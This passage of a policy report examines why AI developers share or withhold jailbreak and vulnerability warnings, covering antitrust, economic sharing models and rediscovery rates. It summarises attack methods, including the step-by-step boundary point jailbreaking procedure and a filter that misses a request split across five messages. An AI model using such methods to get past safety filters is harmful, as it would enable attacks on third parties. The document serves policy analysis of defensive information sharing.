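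US antitrust authorities don't seem to have publicly taken action against any companies for sharing security information. When the agencies issued their 2014 statement, the antitrust division had reviewed only the energy companies' arrangement and had found nothing wrong with it. The lack of cases may be partly because cautious lawyers kept companies away from anything doubtful. But banks and other competitors have exchanged warnings through ISACs since the late 1990s, so the authorities have had plenty of opportunity to object.

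Antitrust law can still delay sharing. The Forum was founded in 2023 and announced its agreement in March 2025, and working out the legal safeguards may explain some of that gap. A small company that makes a code editor may not have an antitrust lawyer and might find it easier to say nothing.

A company that is unsure about an exchange can describe it to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would challenge it. The energy companies' non-profit did this in 2000. The Forum doesn't appear to have published such a letter. A letter wouldn't bind private plaintiffs, but it would answer much of Meserole's question.

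### Why distillation is a harder case

Meserole said guidance would be especially valuable on adversarial distillation, in which a company trains its model on a rival's outputs at scale without permission. In his testimony, he argued that this is a security problem because the copy gains the original model's abilities without its safeguards. If the copier releases the model openly, criminals can use those abilities.

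Distillation also threatens developers' profits, since the copy may compete with the original at a lower price. An image leak, by contrast, harms the developer's own users. If several leading developers work together to stop a cheaper competitor, antitrust authorities have an obvious reason to examine their cooperation closely.

Suppose a developer notices thousands of accounts sending similar questions to collect training data. It could warn rivals about the pattern of questions, which is technical information. The names of the accounts, however, could amount to a customer list, and an agreement among developers to cut off the company behind them could be a boycott. The 2015 Act protects neither customer lists nor boycotts, and distillation may not count as a cybersecurity threat if the copier only broke the terms of service. It would be safer to share the pattern and let each developer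 decide alone which accounts to block.

Daniel told Roll Call that the Act's definitions could arguably cover "a lot of what we need for AI", but that Congress should add distillation. Caution seems justified when sharing information about distillation, because a developer may have to name a rival's accounts. It has no similar reason to withhold a description of an ordinary flaw, such as how its chatbot leaked data.

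### Industry councils and a planned standards body

Some security discussions between companies and the government took place under the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which let industry councils meet officials without following the usual open-meeting rules for federal advisory committees. The Department of Homeland Security ended CIPAC in March 2025, and its intended successor is ANCHOR-CI.

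CIPAC's protections were not a general antitrust exemption, though people often describe them as a liability shield. Only Congress could create such an exemption, so the department couldn't do it through ANCHOR-CI. Developers never needed CIPAC to contact a rival directly. Losing it mainly makes it riskier for companies to speak frankly in front of officials, since what they say may become public. Meserole asked for clarity on that risk too.

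Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a body to set AI safety standards without government oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it, apparently as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three had been discussing the idea before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing.

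Such a body could turn each known recurring flaw into a test that any developer can run. Antitrust law generally allows competitors to write standards together, but courts look at whether the standard shuts out other companies. Three market leaders could, for instance, require an expensive audit that a smaller developer can't afford, and persuade large customers to buy only from companies that pass. They would also take a legal risk by agreeing not to release any model that fails, because that comes close to the joint promise to delay. The risk would be much lower if the body published its tests for everyone and each developer decided for itself how to respond to a failure.

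## Secrecy and the incentives to share or stay silent

Antitrust law usually lets a developer send a rival a technical warning, but the developer may still prefer to keep quiet. The warning might help an attacker or give away valuable information. Developers can reduce these risks by limiting who sees a warning, but the sender still does the work while the rival gets most of the benefit.

### What a warning can give away

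An attacker who obtains a jailbreak report with a working prompt can copy the prompt, which is the main reason to keep full prompts within a small group. CNAS's proposed severity scale likewise rates a published prompt as more widely spread than a published technique.

A report can also expose how a company's filter works. If it explains that the filter catches a dangerous request in one message but misses the same request spread over five, the reader learns roughly which requests the filter blocks. Without the report, attackers would have to work this out by testing the filter, and a refusal doesn't show how close an attempt came to succeeding.

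In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute developed boundary point jailbreaking, an automated way to do it. As CNAS describes it, the attacker starts with harmful prompts that the model always refuses and adds random distortions until some get through. The attacker then improves the attack text while gradually removing the distortions, keeping the proportion that get through high, until the attack works on normal prompts. A leaked report about the filter could save an attacker much of this effort. To avoid that, the sender can describe the attack without saying how its own filter responded, since the rival only needs to test its own product.

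The third risk is disclosing information about unreleased products. A report that a test model wrote a new kind of cyberattack reveals to rivals what the next release can do. Sometimes the developer can repeat the jailbreak that produced the attack on a released model and report that result instead. Otherwise it has to wait until the new model is public or keep the description general, as it would for antitrust reasons.

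Vulnerability information can leak even when its circulation is restricted. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) describes two cases involving the coordinator CERT/CC. In January 2003 the security company NGSS cut ties with CERT/CC, claiming that CERT/CC had passed NGSS's findings to third parties, including potential competitors. In the other case, a hacker intercepted CERT/CC documents about a serious flaw in Sun Microsystems software and posted the details to a public mailing list.

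Very tight limits on sharing can also keep information from the people who most need it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that this can happen when nobody is assigned to receive the information. For example, a jailbreak report that reaches only a rival's lawyers is safe from attackers but won't improve the rival's model.

### Why a company may share nothing

The standard economic account of the second problem comes from Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*. Their model has two companies, and each chooses how much to spend on security. The first company picks its spending, x₁, to make this total as small as possible:

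P(x₁, θ₂x₂) · L₁ + x₁

L₁ is what a breach would cost the company, and P is the probability of one. P falls when the company spends more, and also when the second company, which spends x₂, shares a larger fraction θ₂ of what it learns.

In the simplest version, a dollar's worth of shared knowledge replaces a dollar of the receiving company's own spending. If companies A and B would each spend 10 on their own, and a company that shares passes on half of what it learns, the formulas give these amounts.

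| | B shares | B doesn't share |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | A spends 6.7, B spends 6.7 | A spends 10, B spends 5 |
| A doesn't share | A spends 5, B spends 10 | A spends 10, B spends 10 |

Both companies are equally secure in all four cases, because each buys whatever protection it doesn't get from the other. When both share, their combined spending falls from 20 to 13.3. But if B shares, A can save a further 1.7 by keeping its own findings to itself, because B then has to spend more and A benefits from half of the increase. Gordon and colleagues conclude that, because of this free riding, companies left to choose will share nothing.

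In the model, A has no reason to refuse to share if B isn't sharing, since A spends 10 either way. But the model assumes that sharing takes no effort. In practice, even an afternoon spent writing a report would make silence the better choice for A.

Gordon and colleagues also excluded any gain from a rival's misfortune from their model, to show that sharing can break down even without that incentive. If a breach drives a company's customers to a competitor, the competitor has another reason to keep quiet.

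Some early evidence suggested that companies behaved this way. In a 2002 survey that Gordon and colleagues cite, about 48% of respondents said their company told nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it told an ISAC. ISACs were still new then, so the survey is weak evidence of how companies use them today.

Sharing doesn't necessarily make each company safer, either. In one of the paper's examples, a company that receives shared information cuts its own spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The company still benefits because it saves more than it expects to lose. That tradeoff may be fine when the company bears the loss itself, but a weapons jailbreak would harm other people.

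For AI developers, the mechanism in the model probably matters less than the direct disadvantages of sharing. A rival that hears about one jailbreak is unlikely to shrink its safety team as a result, but it may fix a weakness that the sender's salespeople could have pointed out to customers.

### A toy example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer finds a flaw that its rival's product also has. By warning the rival, the finder would lose 0.5 in staff time and 2 in competitive advantage. It would gain 1 from preventing a scandal at the rival that would damage public trust in all AI products, and another 1 from the chance that the rival returns the favour. Overall the finder would lose 0.5, so it stays silent, and the rival suffers an avoidable loss of 10.

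The warning would have made the two companies 9.5 better off in total. The rival would have paid for it, but it can't tell what a warning is worth until it hears the contents, and then it no longer needs to pay.

The table shows how different arrangements would change the finder's decision.

| Arrangement | Cost of sharing | Benefit of sharing | Finder's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 2 | −0.5 |
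| Repeated dealings | 2.5 | 4 | +1.5 |
| Neutral body that credits the finder | 1.2 | 2 | +0.8 |
| Neutral body that keeps the finder anonymous to everyone | 1.2 | 1 | −0.2 |
| Liability for staying silent | 2.5 | 3 | +0.5 |
| Liability for what the warning admits | 3.5 | 2 | −1.5 |

A finder that shares might have a 10% chance of later receiving a warning in return that saves it 10. If the companies deal with each other for years, and each warns only those that have warned it, the chance might rise to 30%. The expected benefit is then 3, and the finder gains by sharing, as it would with any chance above 15%.

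This arrangement is fragile because a developer that receives nothing from a rival can't tell whether the rival has found nothing or is holding back. A developer with a much stronger security team than its rivals would also give more warnings than it gets.

A neutral body could write the report, remove the finder's name and control who reads it. In the example, this cuts the staff cost to 0.2 and the lost advantage to 1. But a rival that doesn't know who helped it can't share anything in return, and without that benefit the finder is again worse off for sharing. The body can solve this by privately recording who contributes and giving contributors better access. MITRE's incident exchange does something similar when it considers reporting organisations for membership. The Frontier Model Forum acts as a neutral body for its six members, but it hasn't said whether members that contribute little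 receive less.

Liability can encourage sharing or discourage it. Gordon and colleagues suggest that a sharing organisation charge each member for the losses that the others suffer. Each member would also receive a fixed payment, set so that nobody pays anything on average if everyone shares and spends as they should. In the toy example, the finder would share if charged more than one-twentieth of the loss. A charge of one-tenth would make silence cost 1.

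To run such a scheme, the organisation would have to know what each member lost. That might be possible for stolen customer data, but it would be very difficult for a jailbreak whose victims neither company knows. The finder would also have more reason to stay silent if its warning could be used in court to prove that it knew about a flaw in its own product. In the last row of the table, this risk adds 1 to the cost.

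### When closer competition helps

Gal-Or and Ghose reach a more hopeful conclusion by adding customers and prices. In their economic model, two companies decide how much to invest in security and how much to share, then set their prices. Sharing can increase demand for both products because customers have more confidence when the makers cooperate on security. It also has a "leakage cost", the business a company loses if word of its flaws gets out.

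In this model, close competitors can share the most. When customers see two products as near substitutes, the companies tend to cut prices to win them over. If A's information makes B's product more attractive, B has less need to undercut A, so A can keep its own price higher too. Avoiding a price war is worth more when the products are closer substitutes.

A company benefits from sharing only if sharing increases demand enough to make up for the customers it loses when its rival looks safer. Companies also share less when customers are very sensitive to price, because each company then sells less and gains less from any improvement.

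Gal-Or and Ghose also find that firms have less incentive to share knowledge that makes it cheaper for a rival to serve each customer, because the rival can then lower its prices. AI filters run on every request, so telling a rival how to build a cheaper one would lower its running costs, whereas telling it about a jailbreak mainly saves its researchers time. Developers should therefore be more willing to share attacks than efficient defences. The Forum says its members have shared improved safety protocols as well as jailbreaks, so any such difference is a matter of degree.

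Customers probably do not reward AI developers for sharing. Someone choosing between Claude and Gemini is unlikely to have heard of the Forum's agreement, and the Forum publishes almost nothing that would help a buyer judge it. Large businesses and governments may care more, since they often ask suppliers about security before signing a contract.

Gal-Or and Ghose also find that a body acting for its members' joint profit would have them share more than they would choose to separately, but still less than is best for society, because it ignores the benefit to customers. Sharing also increases when one company commits first, since the other then has a reason to follow. Anthropic's early warning to rivals about many-shot jailbreaking could have had this effect, though outsiders cannot tell.

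### Pressure to repair a shared flaw

A warning prevents harm only if the recipient acts on it. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* argues that the publication deadline in coordinated disclosure affects both how fast a vendor produces a patch and how good the patch is, so a body such as CERT/CC can use the deadline to influence vendors. A short deadline pushes a vendor to work faster but leaves less time for testing.

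Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010), in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, found evidence that how quickly a vendor patches a flaw depends on rivals in its own market and also on companies in other markets that share the flaw. They compared flaws shared by different numbers of vendors and measured how long the vendors took to release patches. Competition for customers can't explain the influence of companies in other markets. A likelier explanation is that when one vendor publishes a patch, attackers learn about the flaw and can try to exploit it in other vendors' products.

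AI developers avoid much of this pressure when they fix hosted products without telling anyone. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in a chatbot and publishes nothing, Google's customers have no reason to ask whether Google has fixed the same flaw.

Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012) found in *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities* that vendors also patched faster under legislative pressure. Their data come from ordinary software. A legal deadline would probably do less for jailbreaks, because developers can rarely eliminate them.

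### How often two people find the same flaw

Staying silent about a flaw is less risky if nobody else is likely to find it. Two studies from 2017 measured how often someone else does, and their results look very different.

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined more than 2,600 vulnerabilities in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They counted a flaw as rediscovered only if two different parties had reported it. In an earlier version, they had mistakenly counted some duplicates as rediscoveries when Google's automatic testing system had created them or one person had reported them several times.

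Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied about 200 zero-day vulnerabilities from a private stockpile. Zero-day vulnerabilities are flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about. RAND announced the research in *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017), and CyberScoop reported the rates.

| Vulnerabilities | Share that someone else also found | Source |
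|---|---|---|
| Chrome, 2009 to 2017 | 10.8% | Herr and colleagues |
| Firefox | 14% | Herr and colleagues |
| Android, 2016 to 2017 | 21.9% | Herr and colleagues |
| All software in the study | 12.7% | Herr and colleagues |
| Private stockpile, after 90 days | 0.87% | CyberScoop |
| Private stockpile, after one year | 5.7% | CyberScoop |
| Private stockpile, after 14 years | 40% | CyberScoop |

Both sets of figures can be right. Chrome is popular, and people who report bugs in it often search with similar tools, so they tend to find the same bugs. The owners of a stockpile keep the flaws that others have missed, and those flaws lasted 6.9 years on average. If two groups had found the same flaw and both kept it secret, the RAND study would presumably have missed the overlap.

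When other people do find a flaw, they often find it quickly. For Chrome and Android, Herr and colleagues found that more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. They also mention Heartbleed, a severe flaw in OpenSSL that went unnoticed for about three years until two teams found it within days of each other.

A low rediscovery rate doesn't settle whether to disclose a flaw. In slides for Black Hat's *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, Ablon gave two possible explanations for a low rate. Flaws may be so common that fixing one barely improves security, or so hard to find that attackers are unlikely to come across the same one. Either would favour keeping a flaw secret, but Ablon added that even a small chance of someone else finding it may be too much risk.

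These rates are for one flaw in one product. A flaw that recurs across products gives outsiders more chances to find it. If five products had the same flaw, and each year there was an independent 5.7% chance of someone finding it in each product, the chance of someone finding it in at least one of them in a year would be about 25%.

### When everyone searches with the same AI

AI tools seem to have made rediscovery much more common. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, wrote that by April 2026 his team was getting five to ten reports a day, most of them correct, up from two or three a week about two years earlier (quoted in Willison, 2026). He added that every day more than one person reported the same bug, which had never happened before.

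Linux creator Linus Torvalds blamed people "finding the same things with the same tools" for making the kernel's security list almost unmanageable, according to TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'*. *Security bugs*, in the Linux kernel documentation, now tells anyone who finds a bug with AI help to treat it as public, because several researchers often find such bugs on the same day.

Rediscovery can end an embargo early. iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* reports a case from May 2026 involving a Linux flaw that let ordinary users gain greater control of a machine. Developer Greg Dahlman said that AI had made bugs much easier to find but hadn't made them as much easier to fix, so shorter embargoes wouldn't solve the problem.

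An attacker may not need the best AI model to repeat a discovery. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether less advanced models could find vulnerabilities that AI had already discovered in real software. Across all runs, the models found most of these vulnerabilities, though no single run did. Each model found about 12 to 20 more in four attempts than in one, and combining different models helped further because they missed different vulnerabilities. The test gave the models the files that contained the flaws, whereas an attacker would usually have to search the whole program.

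Outsiders also find vulnerabilities that companies have kept secret. At the CVE Program's July forum, Ken Williams of Broadcom said that organisations may find a vulnerability internally and then receive the same finding from outside months later.

None of these accounts gives a rate that can be compared with those from 2017. Anyone can also run an AI tool on the kernel's source code, whereas a closed chatbot's source code isn't public, but people can look for jailbreaks without it. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to CNAS, and FAR.AI's random attacks on Grok 4.5 also found many cheaply. A developer that finds a jailbreak this way should expect others to find it too.

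The sooner a rival would find a flaw on its own, the less a company gains by staying silent about it. If the rival's tools will find the flaw next week, the company gives up little advantage by warning the rival today. The extra week can still matter to the rival if attackers are running the same tools.

Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, point out that coordinated disclosure assumes flaws are hard enough to find that nobody else will find one before the vendor fixes it. They checked whether AI had already changed disclosure patterns, using more than 300,000 CVE records and the timelines of about 1,400 disclosures. The number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, but the times from report to fix and from disclosure to attack had not noticeably changed. So far, the evidence supports shorter embargoes more because of duplicate discovery than because of faster attacks.

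### Does the Fable 5 response discourage candour?

When Amazon's report of a jailbreak led the government to restrict Claude Fable 5 in June, other developers saw that they could lose a product by admitting a flaw. In the toy example, this corresponds to a greater downside to sharing. A developer might reasonably worry that a rival would pass its private warning to officials, who might then treat a modest weakness as an emergency.

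The response could also encourage companies to report a rival's jailbreak to the government in the hope of getting the rival's product taken off the market. Nothing public suggests that Amazon had this motive, but a developer that fears such a report has less reason to tell competitors about its own weaknesses.

Security specialists told Axios that developers might remove abilities that defenders rely on if they feared punishment for models that can find vulnerabilities. That would affect what companies build more than what they disclose. Axios also reported that the administration described Katie Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" after she publicly disputed the seriousness of Amazon's findings. This may have made other outside experts less willing to comment.

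Anthropic became more open afterwards, with its draft severity scale and its reporting programme that requires no non-disclosure agreement. But it did so under heavy government pressure, and a company can disclose more to officials while telling its rivals less. Outsiders can't tell whether other developers now share less, because they can't count the warnings that go unsent.

Overall, the response probably discourages voluntary warnings, mainly because companies can't predict what officials will do with them. A more predictable system would help. CNAS proposes matching the response to the severity of the jailbreak, from fixing it, to limiting access to users who verify their identity, to taking the model offline. If companies expected a report of a minor jailbreak to lead only to a fix, they would have less reason to hide the problem.

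### Why companies leave known flaws unfixed

Even when a company has been warned and the fix is public, it may decide not to use the fix, sometimes because doing so would remove something customers want. GitHub stopped the image leak in Copilot Chat by turning images off. That was acceptable in a coding assistant but would be a greater loss in a chatbot that people use to look at charts or photographs.

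Fixing a jailbreak may make a model less able to do legitimate work. According to Axios, Moussouris argued that any fix for Amazon's jailbreak would make Fable 5 less useful for defending computer systems.

The rarer attacks are, the more legitimate requests a filter blocks for each attack it stops. Suppose a coding assistant receives a million requests a day, 100 of them malicious, and its filter catches 90% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. Each day it stops 90 attacks and refuses about 10,000 legitimate requests. If a specialised biology tool received 10,000 requests a day, 100 of them malicious, the same filter would also stop 90 attacks but refuse only 99 legitimate requests. A developer that knows exactly how a rival's filter works could therefore adopt it for biology and still reject it for programming.

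Chris Nims of Capital One told the CVE Program's forum that engineers can spend longer debating whether attackers could exploit a flaw than they would need to fix it. In the work he described, about 80% of fixes written by AI needed no human changes, although people still reviewed them. AI tools for writing fixes help less when the repair involves retraining a model and checking that it still answers ordinary questions well.

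Developers also don't bear all the harm from vulnerabilities. A developer may lose customers if its chatbot leaks their email, but if the chatbot helps somebody attack a hospital, most of the damage falls on the hospital and its patients. A developer that considers only its own losses will therefore spend too little on preventing such attacks. This may be one reason developers often fix image leaks within weeks but don't plan to fix some serious jailbreaks.

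Launch dates add to the pressure. A company that delays a product to fix a known flaw may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Companies with hosted products are especially tempted to launch first because they can repair the flaw later for every user at once. Users remain exposed until then, and after the launch the repair competes with new features for engineers' time. Launch pressure could explain why Google released Antigravity with flaws inherited from Windsurf, if Google knew about them.
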